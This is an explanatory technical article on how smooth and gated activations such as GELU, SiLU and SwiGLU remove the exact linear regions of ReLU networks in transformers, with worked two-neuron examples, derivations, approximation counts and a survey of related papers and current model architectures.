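# Smooth and gated activations (GELU, SiLU, SwiGLU) and the loss of exact linear regions in transformers

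## Linear regions in ReLU networks and what a transformer changes

An artificial neural network is a function built from many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, called the bias, to get its pre-activation. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, and passes the result to the next layer. One of the simplest activation functions is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

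Apart from the activation function, each layer of a ReLU network is an affine map, which multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Two affine maps in a row make another affine map, so without an activation function the network would reduce to one matrix and one vector, however many layers it had. ReLU prevents this, but because its graph is two straight lines joined at zero, the network is still piecewise affine. Its input space splits into finitely many linear regions, and within each region the network computes a single affine map.

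Most transformers replace ReLU with smooth functions or with products, and their attention and normalization steps are not piecewise linear either. Strictly speaking, most transformers therefore have no linear regions. How close they come matters to anyone who hopes to explain a model's behaviour one affine map at a time.

### Two neurons, four cells

Take a layer with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two ReLU neurons whose pre-activations are

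z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 2.

Each neuron is on where its pre-activation is positive and off elsewhere. Neuron 1 switches along the line x₁ = x₂, and neuron 2 along x₁ + x₂ = 2. The two lines cross at (1, 1) and cut the plane into four cells. Each cell has a sign code, with 1 for on and 0 for off. In the drawing, x₁ increases to the right and x₂ upwards.

```
   \      01      /
     \          /
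       \      /
         \  /
  00      \/      11
          /\
        /    \
      /        \
    /     10     \
```

| Sign code | Layer output (h₁, h₂) | Jacobian, row by row |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | (x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂ − 2) | (1, −1), (1, 1) |
| 10 | (x₁ − x₂, 0) | (1, −1), (0, 0) |
| 01 | (0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) | (0, 0), (1, 1) |
| 00 | (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 0) |

The Jacobian is the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs at one point. For an affine map, it is the map's matrix. At the input (3, 1), the code is 11 and the output is (2, 2). Raising x₁ by 0.1 raises both outputs by 0.1, which is the change calculated from the Jacobian. This calculation stays exact until the input crosses one of the two lines.

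All four rows of the table fit one formula, h = D(Wx + b), where W and b hold the weights and biases and D is a diagonal matrix with the digits of the sign code on its diagonal. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) uses the same form at any depth, with one such 0/1 matrix per layer. Once every digit is fixed, the whole network is one affine map.

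### How a second layer bends the boundaries

A third neuron takes h₁ and h₂ as inputs and has pre-activation h₁ + h₂ − 1. In cell 11 this equals 2x₁ − 3, so the neuron switches along the vertical line x₁ = 1.5. In cell 10 it equals x₁ − x₂ − 1 and in cell 01 it equals x₁ + x₂ − 3, which give two slanted lines. In cell 00 it is always −1, so the neuron stays off. The new boundary is therefore a vertical segment from (1.5, 0.5) to (1.5, 1.5) with a slanted ray attached at each end, and it bends where it meets the lines of the first layer. Seven of the eight possible codes for three neurons occur, and 001 is impossible because the third neuron is always off in cell 00.

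Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that, for almost all weights, the boundaries of first-layer neurons are hyperplanes (flat sets of one dimension less than the space), and the boundary of a later neuron follows a single hyperplane inside each cell formed by earlier layers. They also prove that every cell is convex for any piecewise linear activation function. This includes leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero, so the geometry depends on the activation being piecewise linear and not on ReLU's zero output for negative inputs.

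For one layer of m neurons with n inputs and boundaries in general position, the number of cells is the sum of the binomial coefficients "m choose i" for i from 0 to n. A blog post by the trading firm Jane Street draws the case of eight neurons in a plane, where 37 of the 256 conceivable codes occur. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that the count may grow exponentially with the number of layers, but this is a maximum, and ordinary networks have far fewer cells. Hanin and Rolnick counted cells in two-dimensional slices through the input space of small networks as they trained the networks to classify handwritten digits. The count began at about half the square of the number of neurons and changed little over 20 passes through the data.

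Neighbouring cells with the same affine map belong to the same linear region, so a region can contain several cells and need not be convex. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature and present a network with two inputs and six hidden neurons for which these definitions give different counts. The network has seven sign codes, five of them on cells with positive area, and its cells merge into three connected regions. For typical weights, the difference between cells and regions is small, since Hanin and Rolnick show that most cells then have distinct Jacobians. Stargalla and colleagues also prove that, under every definition, no efficient algorithm can count regions exactly, even for one hidden layer, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

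### Why interpretability researchers want regions

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes internally. The obvious unit to study is the single neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Researchers usually turn instead to directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, but a direction alone does not always determine the network's answer. In a purely linear network, scaling up a layer's activity would leave the ranking of the answers unchanged. When Black and colleagues scaled up a hidden layer's activity for a picture of a cougar, the classifier's answer changed to cheetah. The direction stayed the same, but the larger values pushed later neurons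 across their thresholds.

In a ReLU network, a sign code records which neurons are on. Within a region where the code is fixed, the network is linear and a direction keeps its meaning. The sign codes and their affine maps together describe completely and exactly what the network computes. Black and colleagues concede that these flat-sided regions, called polytopes, are much harder to reason about than directions, and are worth using only if they improve predictions enough to justify the difficulty. They expect their arguments to apply to smooth activation functions if the polytopes become "soft". That expectation needs checking, which is easier if we separate what the ReLU description offers into four properties.

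1. Constant Jacobian: inside a region, the matrix of first derivatives is the same at every input.
2. Finite code: a finite string of zeros and ones fixes the map completely.
3. Flat boundaries: the borders between regions consist of flat pieces.
4. Exact product: in a network without biases, the Jacobian at an input, multiplied by that input, gives the output exactly.

The exact product lets a researcher split an output into one contribution per input number, and these contributions add up to the output. This requires a network without biases. In the two-neuron layer above, the Jacobian at (3, 1) times the input gives (2, 4), but the true output is (2, 2) because of the bias of −2. The six-neuron network of Stargalla and colleagues has no biases. Where x is positive and y is larger than x, its code is 110110 and its output is −x. At the input (1, 2), the Jacobian is (−1, 0), and its product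 with the input is −1, which equals the output.

### Where a transformer departs from the picture

A language model first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. That vector then runs through the whole model as the residual stream, and every block adds its output to it. A layer has two such blocks. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. Both act on a normalized copy of the stream. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes a small character-level model of this kind, whose layer comes down to four lines:

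```
n = norm(x)                      (a) normalization
x = x + W_o · attention(n)       (b) softmax attention
m = norm(x)                      (a) normalization
x = x + W_out · act(W_in · m)    (c) smooth activation function
                                 (d) in gated models, a product
```

The additions and matrix multiplications preserve piecewise linearity, because sums and compositions of piecewise linear functions are piecewise linear. Piecewise linearity can fail at the four marked places.

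Normalization divides the vector by a measure of its size, so doubling the input leaves the output almost unchanged. Attention multiplies two projections of the stream to compute a score for each pair of positions, turns the scores into positive weights with softmax, which involves exponentials, and uses the weights to average a third projection. The activation function in this small model is GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. Many newer models have a gated MLP, which passes one projection of the vector through an activation function and multiplies the result by another projection of the same vector. The product of two quantities that both depend on the input is curved even when each is linear in the input.

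Putting ReLU back into a transformer's MLPs restores the linear regions inside each MLP, as a function of the normalized vector that enters it. The transformer as a whole is still not piecewise linear, because attention and normalization remain curved. Even within one MLP, there are far too many regions to list. The small model has 1,536 neurons per MLP acting on a vector of 384 numbers. With ReLU and boundaries in general position, the binomial formula gives more than 10³⁷⁰ cells for a single layer. A researcher can do little more than read off the code of the cell that a given input falls in.

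The other consequence is that smooth models lose exact linear regions completely. GELU, SiLU, softmax and normalization (with the small constant that guards against division by zero) are all analytic, meaning that a power series reproduces them near any point. Every function composed from them is analytic too. If an analytic function is affine on some ball of inputs, however small, it is affine everywhere. A transformer made only of these parts therefore has no linear region, unless the entire model is one affine map. The four properties can hold only approximately, or under a condition such as holding the attention weights fixed. Theorists have had to use other tools to measure the complexity of smooth networks. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* lists work that used topological measures, and other work that built a piecewise linear network close to the smooth one and counted its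 regions instead.

### Which activations current models use

Most open-weight models now have gated MLPs. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (last updated in April 2026), Sebastian Raschka finds that the models of 2024 and 2025 are structurally close to GPT-2 from 2019. He counts the move from GELU to SwiGLU, a gated block built on SiLU, among the few refinements. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls SwiGLU the default. Its analysis suggests that developers like SwiGLU because gating makes training converge faster while leaving the gap between performance on training data and on new data about the same.

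The largest of these models are mixtures of experts. In place of one MLP, each layer has hundreds of smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters whose layers have 384 routed experts, six of which are active for each token alongside one shared expert. The experts use SwiGLU, but during training DeepSeek clamped one factor of the product to the range from −10 to 10 and capped the gate at 10, to suppress extreme values that had destabilized training. These clamps are piecewise linear, so they add a few kinks to an otherwise smooth function. The router also creates boundaries, and on a larger scale, because it chooses among trillions of possible sets of six experts. The output can jump when that choice changes, which never happens in a ReLU network because neighbouring affine maps always agree at their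 border. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) keeps DeepSeek's standard expert design in all 40 layers.

Newer releases follow the same pattern. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists SwiGLU for Marin's November 2026 base model, a mixture of experts with 535 billion parameters, and for October's Domyn Edge, a 3.9-billion-parameter model with an ordinary MLP in every layer.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family is the notable exception. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports squared ReLU in the expert layers of a model with 31.6 billion parameters, and no biases on any linear layer. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest member, which has 550 billion parameters and a similar hybrid of attention, experts and Mamba layers, which process text through a running state. But the family does not avoid smooth activations entirely. *Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026), which describes training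 a variant of the Nemotron 3 design, mentions SiLU inside the Mamba layers.

Squared ReLU outputs z² for a positive pre-activation and zero otherwise, and it keeps some of the ReLU properties on the checklist but not others. Neurons still switch on and off at a sharp threshold, so within one expert the sign codes and the flat boundaries are exact. Loshchilov and Ginsburg observe that multiplying the pre-activations by a positive number leaves the set of active neurons unchanged and changes the output quadratically. Inside a cell the map is therefore quadratic, and the Jacobian varies with the input. Without biases, the Jacobian times the input equals twice the output, whereas for ReLU it equals the output. In the two-neuron layer with the bias removed, the input (3, 1) gives pre-activations of 2 and 4 and outputs of 4 and 16, while the product is 8 and 32.

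## GELU: how far one smooth neuron departs from ReLU

GELU, the Gaussian Error Linear Unit, is the activation function of GPT-2 and of many models that followed it. It multiplies the pre-activation z by a number between 0 and 1:

GELU(z) = zΦ(z)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is less than z. It rises smoothly from near 0 when z is very negative to near 1 when z is very positive, and equals ½ at z = 0. Replacing Φ with a step from 0 to 1 at z = 0 turns the formula into ReLU. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the function in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) as the average result of randomly keeping z or setting it to zero, where Φ(z) is the probability of keeping it.

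### Why no piece of the curve is straight

The derivative of Φ is the bell curve φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π), and the derivative of φ is −zφ(z). The product rule then gives

GELU′(z) = Φ(z) + zφ(z)

GELU″(z) = φ(z)(2 − z²)

Since φ is never zero, GELU's second derivative is zero only at z = √2 and z = −√2. A constant slope over an interval would require the second derivative to be zero throughout that interval, so GELU's slope is not constant on any interval. When the input moves along a neuron's weight vector, the neuron's output follows this curve, so a GELU layer has no exact linear region.

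As the input increases, GELU's slope starts near 0, falls to −0.129 at −√2 and returns to 0 at about −0.75, where GELU reaches its minimum of −0.170. The slope is exactly ½ at zero, reaches 1 at about 0.75, peaks at 1.129 at √2 and then falls back towards 1. It must exceed 1 because the output at 0.75 is 0.17 below the line y = x, and GELU can only approach that line by rising more steeply than it.

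Engineers who run networks in low-precision arithmetic need these ranges, and their published figures agree with the ones above. *Memory-Efficient Integer-Only Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a range of −0.13 to 1.13 for GELU's slope. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) gives minimum outputs of −0.1700 for GELU and −0.2785 for SiLU, the similar function z/(1 + e^(−z)).

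### The gap to ReLU

For positive z, ReLU exceeds GELU by z − zΦ(z) = zΦ(−z). For negative z, ReLU is zero and GELU is slightly negative, so the gap is −zΦ(z). In both cases the gap equals |z|Φ(−|z|), so it is the same at z and −z, and GELU is never above ReLU. For SiLU, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) replaces Φ.

| | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap to ReLU | 0.170, at \|z\| ≈ 0.75 | 0.278, at \|z\| ≈ 1.28 |
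| Gap at \|z\| = 2 | 0.046 | 0.238 |
| Gap at \|z\| = 4 | 0.0001 | 0.072 |
| Range of the slope | −0.129 to 1.129 | −0.100 to 1.100 |
| Slope stays within 0.01 of 0 or 1 beyond | \|z\| ≈ 3.07 | \|z\| ≈ 6.26 |
| Largest second derivative | 0.798 | 0.5 |

SiLU approaches ReLU much more slowly because its gap shrinks roughly like e^(−|z|), while GELU's shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2).

The sign of a pre-activation no longer determines the map, but it still limits the output. For GELU, a positive z gives an output between z/2 and z, and a negative z gives an output between −0.17 and 0. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives such limits for a family of activations that includes GELU and SiLU, and uses them to prove when a layer is certain to keep two classes of data apart. A sign code can therefore still support guarantees about a smooth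 layer.

### The two-neuron layer with GELU

The layer in the previous section had pre-activations z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 2. With GELU in place of ReLU, three inputs from the cell with code 11 give different results:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Pre-activations | ReLU output | GELU output | GELU slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 3.9999, 3.9999 | 1.0005, 1.0005 |
| (3, 1) | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.954, 1.954 | 1.085, 1.085 |
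| (3.1, 2.9) | 0.2, 4 | 0.2, 4 | 0.116, 3.9999 | 0.657, 1.0005 |

At (5, 1), far from both lines, the layer behaves like a ReLU layer for practical purposes. Raising x₁ by 0.1 changes the outputs by what the Jacobian predicts, to within 0.00001. At (3, 1) the outputs are only 2% lower than ReLU's, but the same step raises them by 0.108 instead of ReLU's 0.1. At (3.1, 2.9), which is close to neuron 1's line and far from neuron 2's, the first output is little more than half of ReLU's, and the Jacobian's prediction for a step of 0.1 in x₁ is off by 0.004. Unlike with ReLU, the prediction has some error even for very small steps, and the error grows roughly with the square of the step.

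In a ReLU layer, the diagonal matrix that holds the sign code gives both the output and the Jacobian. GELU needs two diagonal matrices, one with the values Φ(z) for the output and one with the slopes Φ(z) + zφ(z) for the Jacobian, so the exact product on the previous section's checklist no longer holds. In a GELU layer without biases, the Jacobian times the input exceeds the output by z²φ(z) for each neuron. This difference reaches its maximum of about 0.29 at |z| = √2.

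With GELU, boundaries stay flat only in the first layer. The third neuron in the earlier example had pre-activation h₁ + h₂ − 1, and with ReLU its boundary included a vertical segment at x₁ = 1.5 that ended in a sharp bend at (1.5, 1.5). With GELU, the set where this pre-activation is zero is a smooth curve. It bulges out to x₁ ≈ 1.67 at the height of the old segment's midpoint and crosses the line x₁ = x₂ near (1.57, 1.57). The third neuron's slope also passes gradually through ½ at this curve instead of jumping from 0 to 1.

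### The scale of the pre-activations

Multiplying every pre-activation by a positive number k multiplies ReLU's outputs by k and leaves the function's shape unchanged. GELU's shape depends on the scale of its input. GELU never differs from ReLU by more than 0.17, so the largest gap shrinks relative to the outputs as k grows. After rescaling, GELU(kz)/k = zΦ(kz), which differs from ReLU(z) by at most 0.17/k. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that GELU becomes ReLU in the limit.

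The average gap shrinks even faster, because fewer pre-activations fall near zero as their spread grows. If a neuron's pre-activations are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s, ReLU's average output is s/√(2π) and GELU's is s²/√(2π(1 + s²)). GELU's average is therefore lower by a fraction 1 − s/√(1 + s²). The shortfall is 55% for s = 0.5, 29% for s = 1, 5% for s = 3 and 0.5% for s = 10.

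For very small pre-activations z, GELU is closer to a straight line than to ReLU. It is approximately z/2 + 0.4z², and SiLU is approximately z/2 + z²/4. *Approximation with SiLU Networks* (Ayena, 2026) uses the squared term to approximate x². The construction shrinks the input, passes it and its negative through SiLU, adds the results so that the linear terms cancel, and scales the sum back up. With the input shrunk tenfold, the formula 200 × (SiLU(0.1x) + SiLU(−0.1x)) gives 3.987 at x = 2, close to the true value of 4. The construction fails with ReLU at any scale, because ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is |x|.

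GELU and SiLU are nearly the same curve at different scales. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggest z/(1 + e^(−1.702z)) as a fast approximation to GELU, accurate to within about 0.02. This is SiLU with its input multiplied by 1.702 and its output divided by the same number. SiLU's largest gap from ReLU is therefore about 1.7 times GELU's.

### What trained models do

No formula gives the scale of a neuron's pre-activations in a trained model. Normalization controls the size of the vector entering the MLP, but the scale also depends on the learned weights and biases, so researchers have to measure it.

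The most direct measurements come from *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (Rossi, 2026). Rossi trained small models with a function similar to GELU that is exactly zero below −1.25, equals its input z above 1.25, and follows a parabola in between that matches GELU's curvature at zero. In three small GPT-style language models, between 79% and 95% of pre-activations fell in the curved middle zone, and fewer than 0.4% fell above it. So at most 21% of pre-activations in any of these models were far enough from zero for GELU's slope to have settled, and nearly all of those were negative. In two small image models, 87% to 89% of pre-activations fell in the middle zone.

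Rossi also let the models learn the width of the curved zone. In the language models, the zone narrowed to between 0.70 and 1.02 on either side of zero, which made the switch sharper than GELU's and closer to ReLU's. Even so, 74% to 88% of their pre-activations fell inside the zone. These models are far smaller than current ones and did not use GELU itself.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) describes how pre-activations are distributed in GPT-2. The study ran 100 million tokens through several small models trained from different random starting points. A neuron counts as universal if each of the other models has a neuron that responds to the same inputs, and 1% to 5% of neurons qualify. Most other neurons have pre-activations close to a normal distribution, whereas universal neurons usually have strongly negative pre-activations and occasionally very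 positive ones. For most tokens, the input to such a neuron falls where GELU is nearly flat, so the neuron should behave more like a ReLU than the others do.

Other papers also find that many of the values are negative. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) reports negative activations for 87% of the MLP neurons in GPT-2 Medium, and for about half in three larger models. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) plots histograms of values before GELU, because GELU maps the highly negative ones close to zero, where they form a large spike. Very large values are rare. *IGLU* (2026) estimates that the tails of the distribution thin out much faster in GPT-2 Small than in a convolutional image network.

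*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines Gemma 3 4B, which has gated MLPs. Most of its neuron outputs are close to zero, but the large ones account for much of the important behaviour and occur where the gate is positive. Treating the gate's slope as 1 in that range roughly predicts which input directions those neurons respond to. ReLU may therefore describe a model's largest neuron outputs fairly well, even if it describes the typical neuron badly.

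### Counting regions at a tolerance

Researchers can still count regions for a smooth network by approximating it with a piecewise linear function that stays within a chosen error. For one GELU neuron, suppose the allowed error is 0.01. A straight line joining two points on a curve whose inputs differ by h is off by at most h² max|f″|/8. GELU's second derivative is at most 0.798, so h can be 0.317. Beyond |z| = 2.68, GELU is within 0.01 of ReLU, so one straight piece on each side is enough. The interval between them has width 5.36 and needs 17 equal pieces, for a total of 19. SiLU bends less sharply but over a much wider range, and the same method gives 35 pieces.

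Pieces of equal length are wasteful because GELU bends most near zero. Eleven are enough if the pieces further out are longer. Engineers working on cheap hardware use fewer and accept more error. *PEANO-ViT* (2024) replaces GELU in image transformers with seven straight pieces. If these meet the true curve at every breakpoint, the largest error is about 0.05. The number of pieces needed grows with the inverse square root of the tolerance, so an error 100 times smaller takes about ten times as many.

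A ReLU neuron contributes one boundary, while an 11-piece piecewise-linear approximation of a GELU neuron contributes ten parallel ones. With this approximation, the two-neuron layer has 11 × 11 = 121 cells, up from four. For the 1,536-neuron MLP in the previous section, the count rises from more than 10³⁷⁰ to more than 10⁷⁵⁰. Unlike the cells of a ReLU network, these cells are partly an artefact of the approximation, because a different tolerance moves the boundaries and changes their number.

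Hu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Model Complexity of Neural Networks with Curve Activation Functions*, turned this idea into a measure of complexity. Their algorithm starts with one tangent line for each neuron and adds more where they most reduce the error. It weights the error by how often the neuron's values fall in each range, so a neuron that stays on a nearly straight stretch of the curve needs few pieces. The algorithm stops when the average error at the network's output falls to a set level. If neuron j of layer i has k_ij pieces, layer i has m_i neurons and the network has d inputs, then the number of linear regions is at most the product over layers of (Σ_j k_ij − m_i + 1)^d.

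Hu and colleagues tested the measure on networks with older S-shaped activations (sigmoid and tanh). A small classifier, trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points, had 45,772 regions at a tolerance of 0.1. Adding a standard penalty on large weights during training reduced the count to 545. Region counts at a fixed tolerance can therefore be used to compare smooth networks, even if no single count is the true one.

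Li, Ma and Wu (2020), in *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms*, prove that a finite sum of ReLUs can match GELU to any accuracy along the whole number line. By their measure, the total size of the weights in that sum can be kept to about 2.7 or less, compared with 1 for a single ReLU. They use this result to extend a bound on the capacity to fit noise, first proved for ReLU networks, to smooth networks.

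Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks*, class GELU and SiLU as "ReLU-like" because their distance from ReLU never exceeds a constant. But they show that when the function to be learned is very smooth, a fixed-depth network with smooth activations improves at the best possible rate as it widens, whereas a fixed-depth ReLU network cannot because its depth limits the rate.

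### How small errors add up

Replacing GELU with ReLU in a trained MLP, with nothing else changed, raises each neuron's output by between 0 and 0.17. Whether these errors cancel depends on the next weight matrix. If its weights have random signs, the total error grows with the square root of the number of neurons, which is about 39 for 1,536 neurons. If the signs line up, it grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The errors then pass through later layers. Hu and colleagues bound the average error after each layer by the error made there, plus the earlier error multiplied by the average size of the layer's Jacobian, plus a remainder for curvature. In their trained networks, errors made in early layers affected the output more than errors made in late ones.

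Small differences in slope can compound across layers. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) calculates that the average squared slope is 0.456 for GELU and 0.5 for ReLU when pre-activations follow the standard normal distribution. If the starting weights are scaled for ReLU, the squared gradient in a GELU network shrinks by a factor of 0.912 per layer, so about 16% of it remains after 20 layers in a plain stack. This affects transformers less because the residual stream carries the signal past each block.

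Tests on trained transformers suggest that an error of 0.17 is too large to ignore. In *I-BERT* (2021), an approximation to GELU with a maximum error of 0.068 significantly reduced accuracy, and one with a maximum error of 0.018 did better. In *A Flexible Template for Edge Generative AI* (2024), the quick substitute for GELU, which is off by at most 0.02, changed 5% of an image transformer's predicted labels. A closer approximation changed 0.65%. GPT-2 was much less sensitive. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 37.92 with the first approximation and 37.74 with the second. *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (2024), which covers running models on encrypted data, describes plain ReLU as too inaccurate a replacement for GELU. Other methods it covers treat GELU as zero below −4 and use polynomials only around the centre.

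The damage also depends on which neurons lose their negative outputs. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, selected the neurons whose pre-activations were furthest from a normal distribution. They set these neurons' negative pre-activations to zero just before SiLU, so negative inputs gave zero, as in ReLU, and positive inputs were unaffected. Doing this to 2% of neurons doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, while the same change to randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect. The models became notably worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the damage built up from layer to layer. All these models have gated MLPs, which multiply the activation by a second factor that can enlarge a small error. Still, the experiment shows that some neurons carry information in their negative pre-activations,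 which ReLU would erase.

A fitted approximation can be much cruder than an unadjusted swap to ReLU and still degrade the model less, because fitting makes the errors average out over typical inputs. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced entire GELU MLPs, one at a time, with the single affine map that best matched their outputs on real text. In GPT-2 Large, this raised perplexity by between 0.4% and 3.7%, depending on the layer. In Pythia-2.8B, however, replacing the first layer's MLP raised perplexity by 513%.

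Balogh also looked for areas of the residual stream where the affine map was reliably good enough. In each of three layers of GPT-2 Medium, an algorithm grouped 15,000 tokens into 20 clusters by their position in the stream. Every cluster contained both tokens that needed the full MLP and tokens that did not.

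## SiLU and Swish as a soft choice between regions

SiLU multiplies a pre-activation z by the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Black and colleagues expected smooth networks to have regions in a softened form. *From Hard to Soft* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) had already made that idea precise by treating σ(z) as the probability that an input belongs to the region where the neuron is on. SiLU is then the average of a ReLU neuron's two affine functions, weighted by that probability.

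### ReLU as the larger of two affine functions

A neuron's pre-activation is z = w·x + b, where x is the input, w the weight vector and b the bias. ReLU returns the larger of z and 0, which are both affine functions of x. A function that returns the largest of several affine functions is a max-affine spline. Leaky ReLU is also a max-affine spline, and so is the absolute value, which is the larger of z and −z.

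Balestriero and Baraniuk split the calculation into two steps. The first gives the largest affine function a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0. The second multiplies each function by its weight and adds the results. ReLU needs only one weight, t, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and the output is tz. This t is the neuron's digit in the sign code.

When a neuron's bias is −½‖w‖², the first step amounts to finding whether the input x is closer to w or to the origin. The squared distance from x to the origin is ‖x‖², and the squared distance from x to w is ‖x‖² − 2w·x + ‖w‖². The input is therefore closer to w exactly when w·x − ½‖w‖² is positive, which is when the neuron is on. Any other bias shifts the boundary towards one of the two points. In a probabilistic model, the shift can be explained by one group of inputs being more common than the other.

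### From the nearest point to a probability

Suppose each input is drawn from a mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1 in each coordinate. The "off" component is centered at the origin and the "on" component at w. Balestriero and Baraniuk set the prior odds of on against off to e^(b + ½‖w‖²).

Once x is known, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, e^(w·x − ½‖w‖²). The ‖w‖² terms cancel, leaving odds of e^(w·x + b) = e^z, which correspond to a probability of e^z/(1 + e^z) = σ(z).

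Taking the more probable state every time gives t = 1 whenever z is positive, which is ReLU. Using the probability itself as t gives

σ(z) · z + (1 − σ(z)) · 0 = zσ(z),

which is SiLU. The number σ(z) is the input's soft membership in the neuron's on side.

The two-neuron layer from the earlier sections shows the cancellation at the input (3, 1). Neuron 2 has w = (1, 1) and b = −2, so its prior odds of being on are e^(−1), a probability of 0.27. The input's squared distance is 10 from the origin and 4 from (1, 1), which multiplies the odds by e³. The final odds are e², so the membership is 0.881 and the output is 1.762, compared with 2 for ReLU. Neuron 1 has w = (1, −1) and no bias, so its prior probability is higher, at 0.73. But the input is only a little closer to (1, −1) than to the origin, so the final odds are again e².

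The same method works for other max-affine splines. It turns the absolute value into z·tanh(z) and max-pooling, which keeps the largest number in a group, into an average with softmax weights. Balestriero and Baraniuk list three drawbacks of the hard version. Gradients reach only the selected affine function, so a neuron that is off for every training example stops learning. The slope jumps at the boundary, so the gradient changes suddenly during training. Hard weights also don't show how close an input is to the boundary.

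The "probability" here may not be literal, because the algebra that leads to SiLU holds for any inputs, and Balestriero and Baraniuk do not test whether a trained network's inputs resemble the mixture. Those inputs could not resemble every neuron's mixture at once, because the mixtures differ. In neuron 1's model, the inputs lie around the origin and (1, −1), while in neuron 2's they lie around the origin and (1, 1).

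If a neuron has no bias, z = 0 at the origin, which is the centre of its off group, so an input there has a membership of ½ in the on group. The two groups overlap heavily unless the weight vector w is long. For a newly initialized neuron with no bias and a w of length about 1, Balestriero and Baraniuk's formula gives prior probabilities of 0.62 for the active state and 0.38 for the inactive one, although they describe this prior as slightly favouring the inactive state.

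### Entropy and the parameter β

SiLU's weight also solves an optimization problem that involves no Gaussians. The entropy of t,

H(t) = −t log t − (1 − t) log(1 − t),

measures how undecided a weight is. It is zero at t = 0 and t = 1, and it peaks at 0.693 when t = ½. ReLU's weight maximizes tz over all t between 0 and 1. If we add the entropy and maximize tz + H(t) instead, the derivative with respect to t is z − log(t/(1 − t)). It is zero when the log-odds of t equal z, so t = σ(z).

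Balestriero and Baraniuk then introduce a parameter β between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between the two terms:

maximize βtz + (1 − β)H(t).

Setting the derivative to zero gives log(t/(1 − t)) = βz/(1 − β), so

t = σ(ηz), with η = β/(1 − β).

The neuron's output is zσ(ηz), which is Swish, an activation function that earlier researchers had found by experiment. At β = ½, η is 1 and Swish is SiLU. As β approaches 1, the entropy term disappears, η grows without limit, and Swish approaches ReLU. At β = 0, only the entropy term remains, so t is ½ for every input and the neuron computes the linear function z/2.

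At the input (3, 1), where both neurons have z = 2, the family gives these values:

| β | η | Membership t | Output tz | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.661 | 1.322 | 0.810 |
| 0.5 (SiLU) | 1 | 0.881 | 1.762 | 1.091 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.998 | 1.995 | 1.012 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 (ReLU) | ∞ | 1 | 2 | 1 |

*DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) writes Swish as xσ(βx), so its β is the η used here. Setting β = 1 there gives SiLU, but in Balestriero and Baraniuk's notation it gives ReLU.

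Swish is zσ(ηz), where η = β/(1 − β). Changing β only rescales SiLU's curve, so the largest gap between Swish and ReLU is 0.278/η, or 0.031 at β = 0.9. GELU is not in the Swish family, but its approximation zσ(1.702z) is, with β ≈ 0.63.

### Noise in the decision and noise in the value

GELU can also be read probabilistically, as the average result of keeping z with probability Φ(z) and otherwise replacing it with zero. Hendrycks and Gimpel started from dropout, which sets randomly chosen neuron outputs to zero during training. They chose the normal distribution because pre-activations tend to follow it. When they do, Φ(z) is roughly the share of a neuron's other pre-activations that are smaller than z. They found that networks that randomly kept or zeroed z in this way, with no activation function, reached competitive accuracy on handwritten digits and speech.

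A random threshold gives the same average. The threshold ε is drawn from the standard normal distribution, and the output is z if z exceeds ε and zero otherwise. When z passes, the noise does not change its value.

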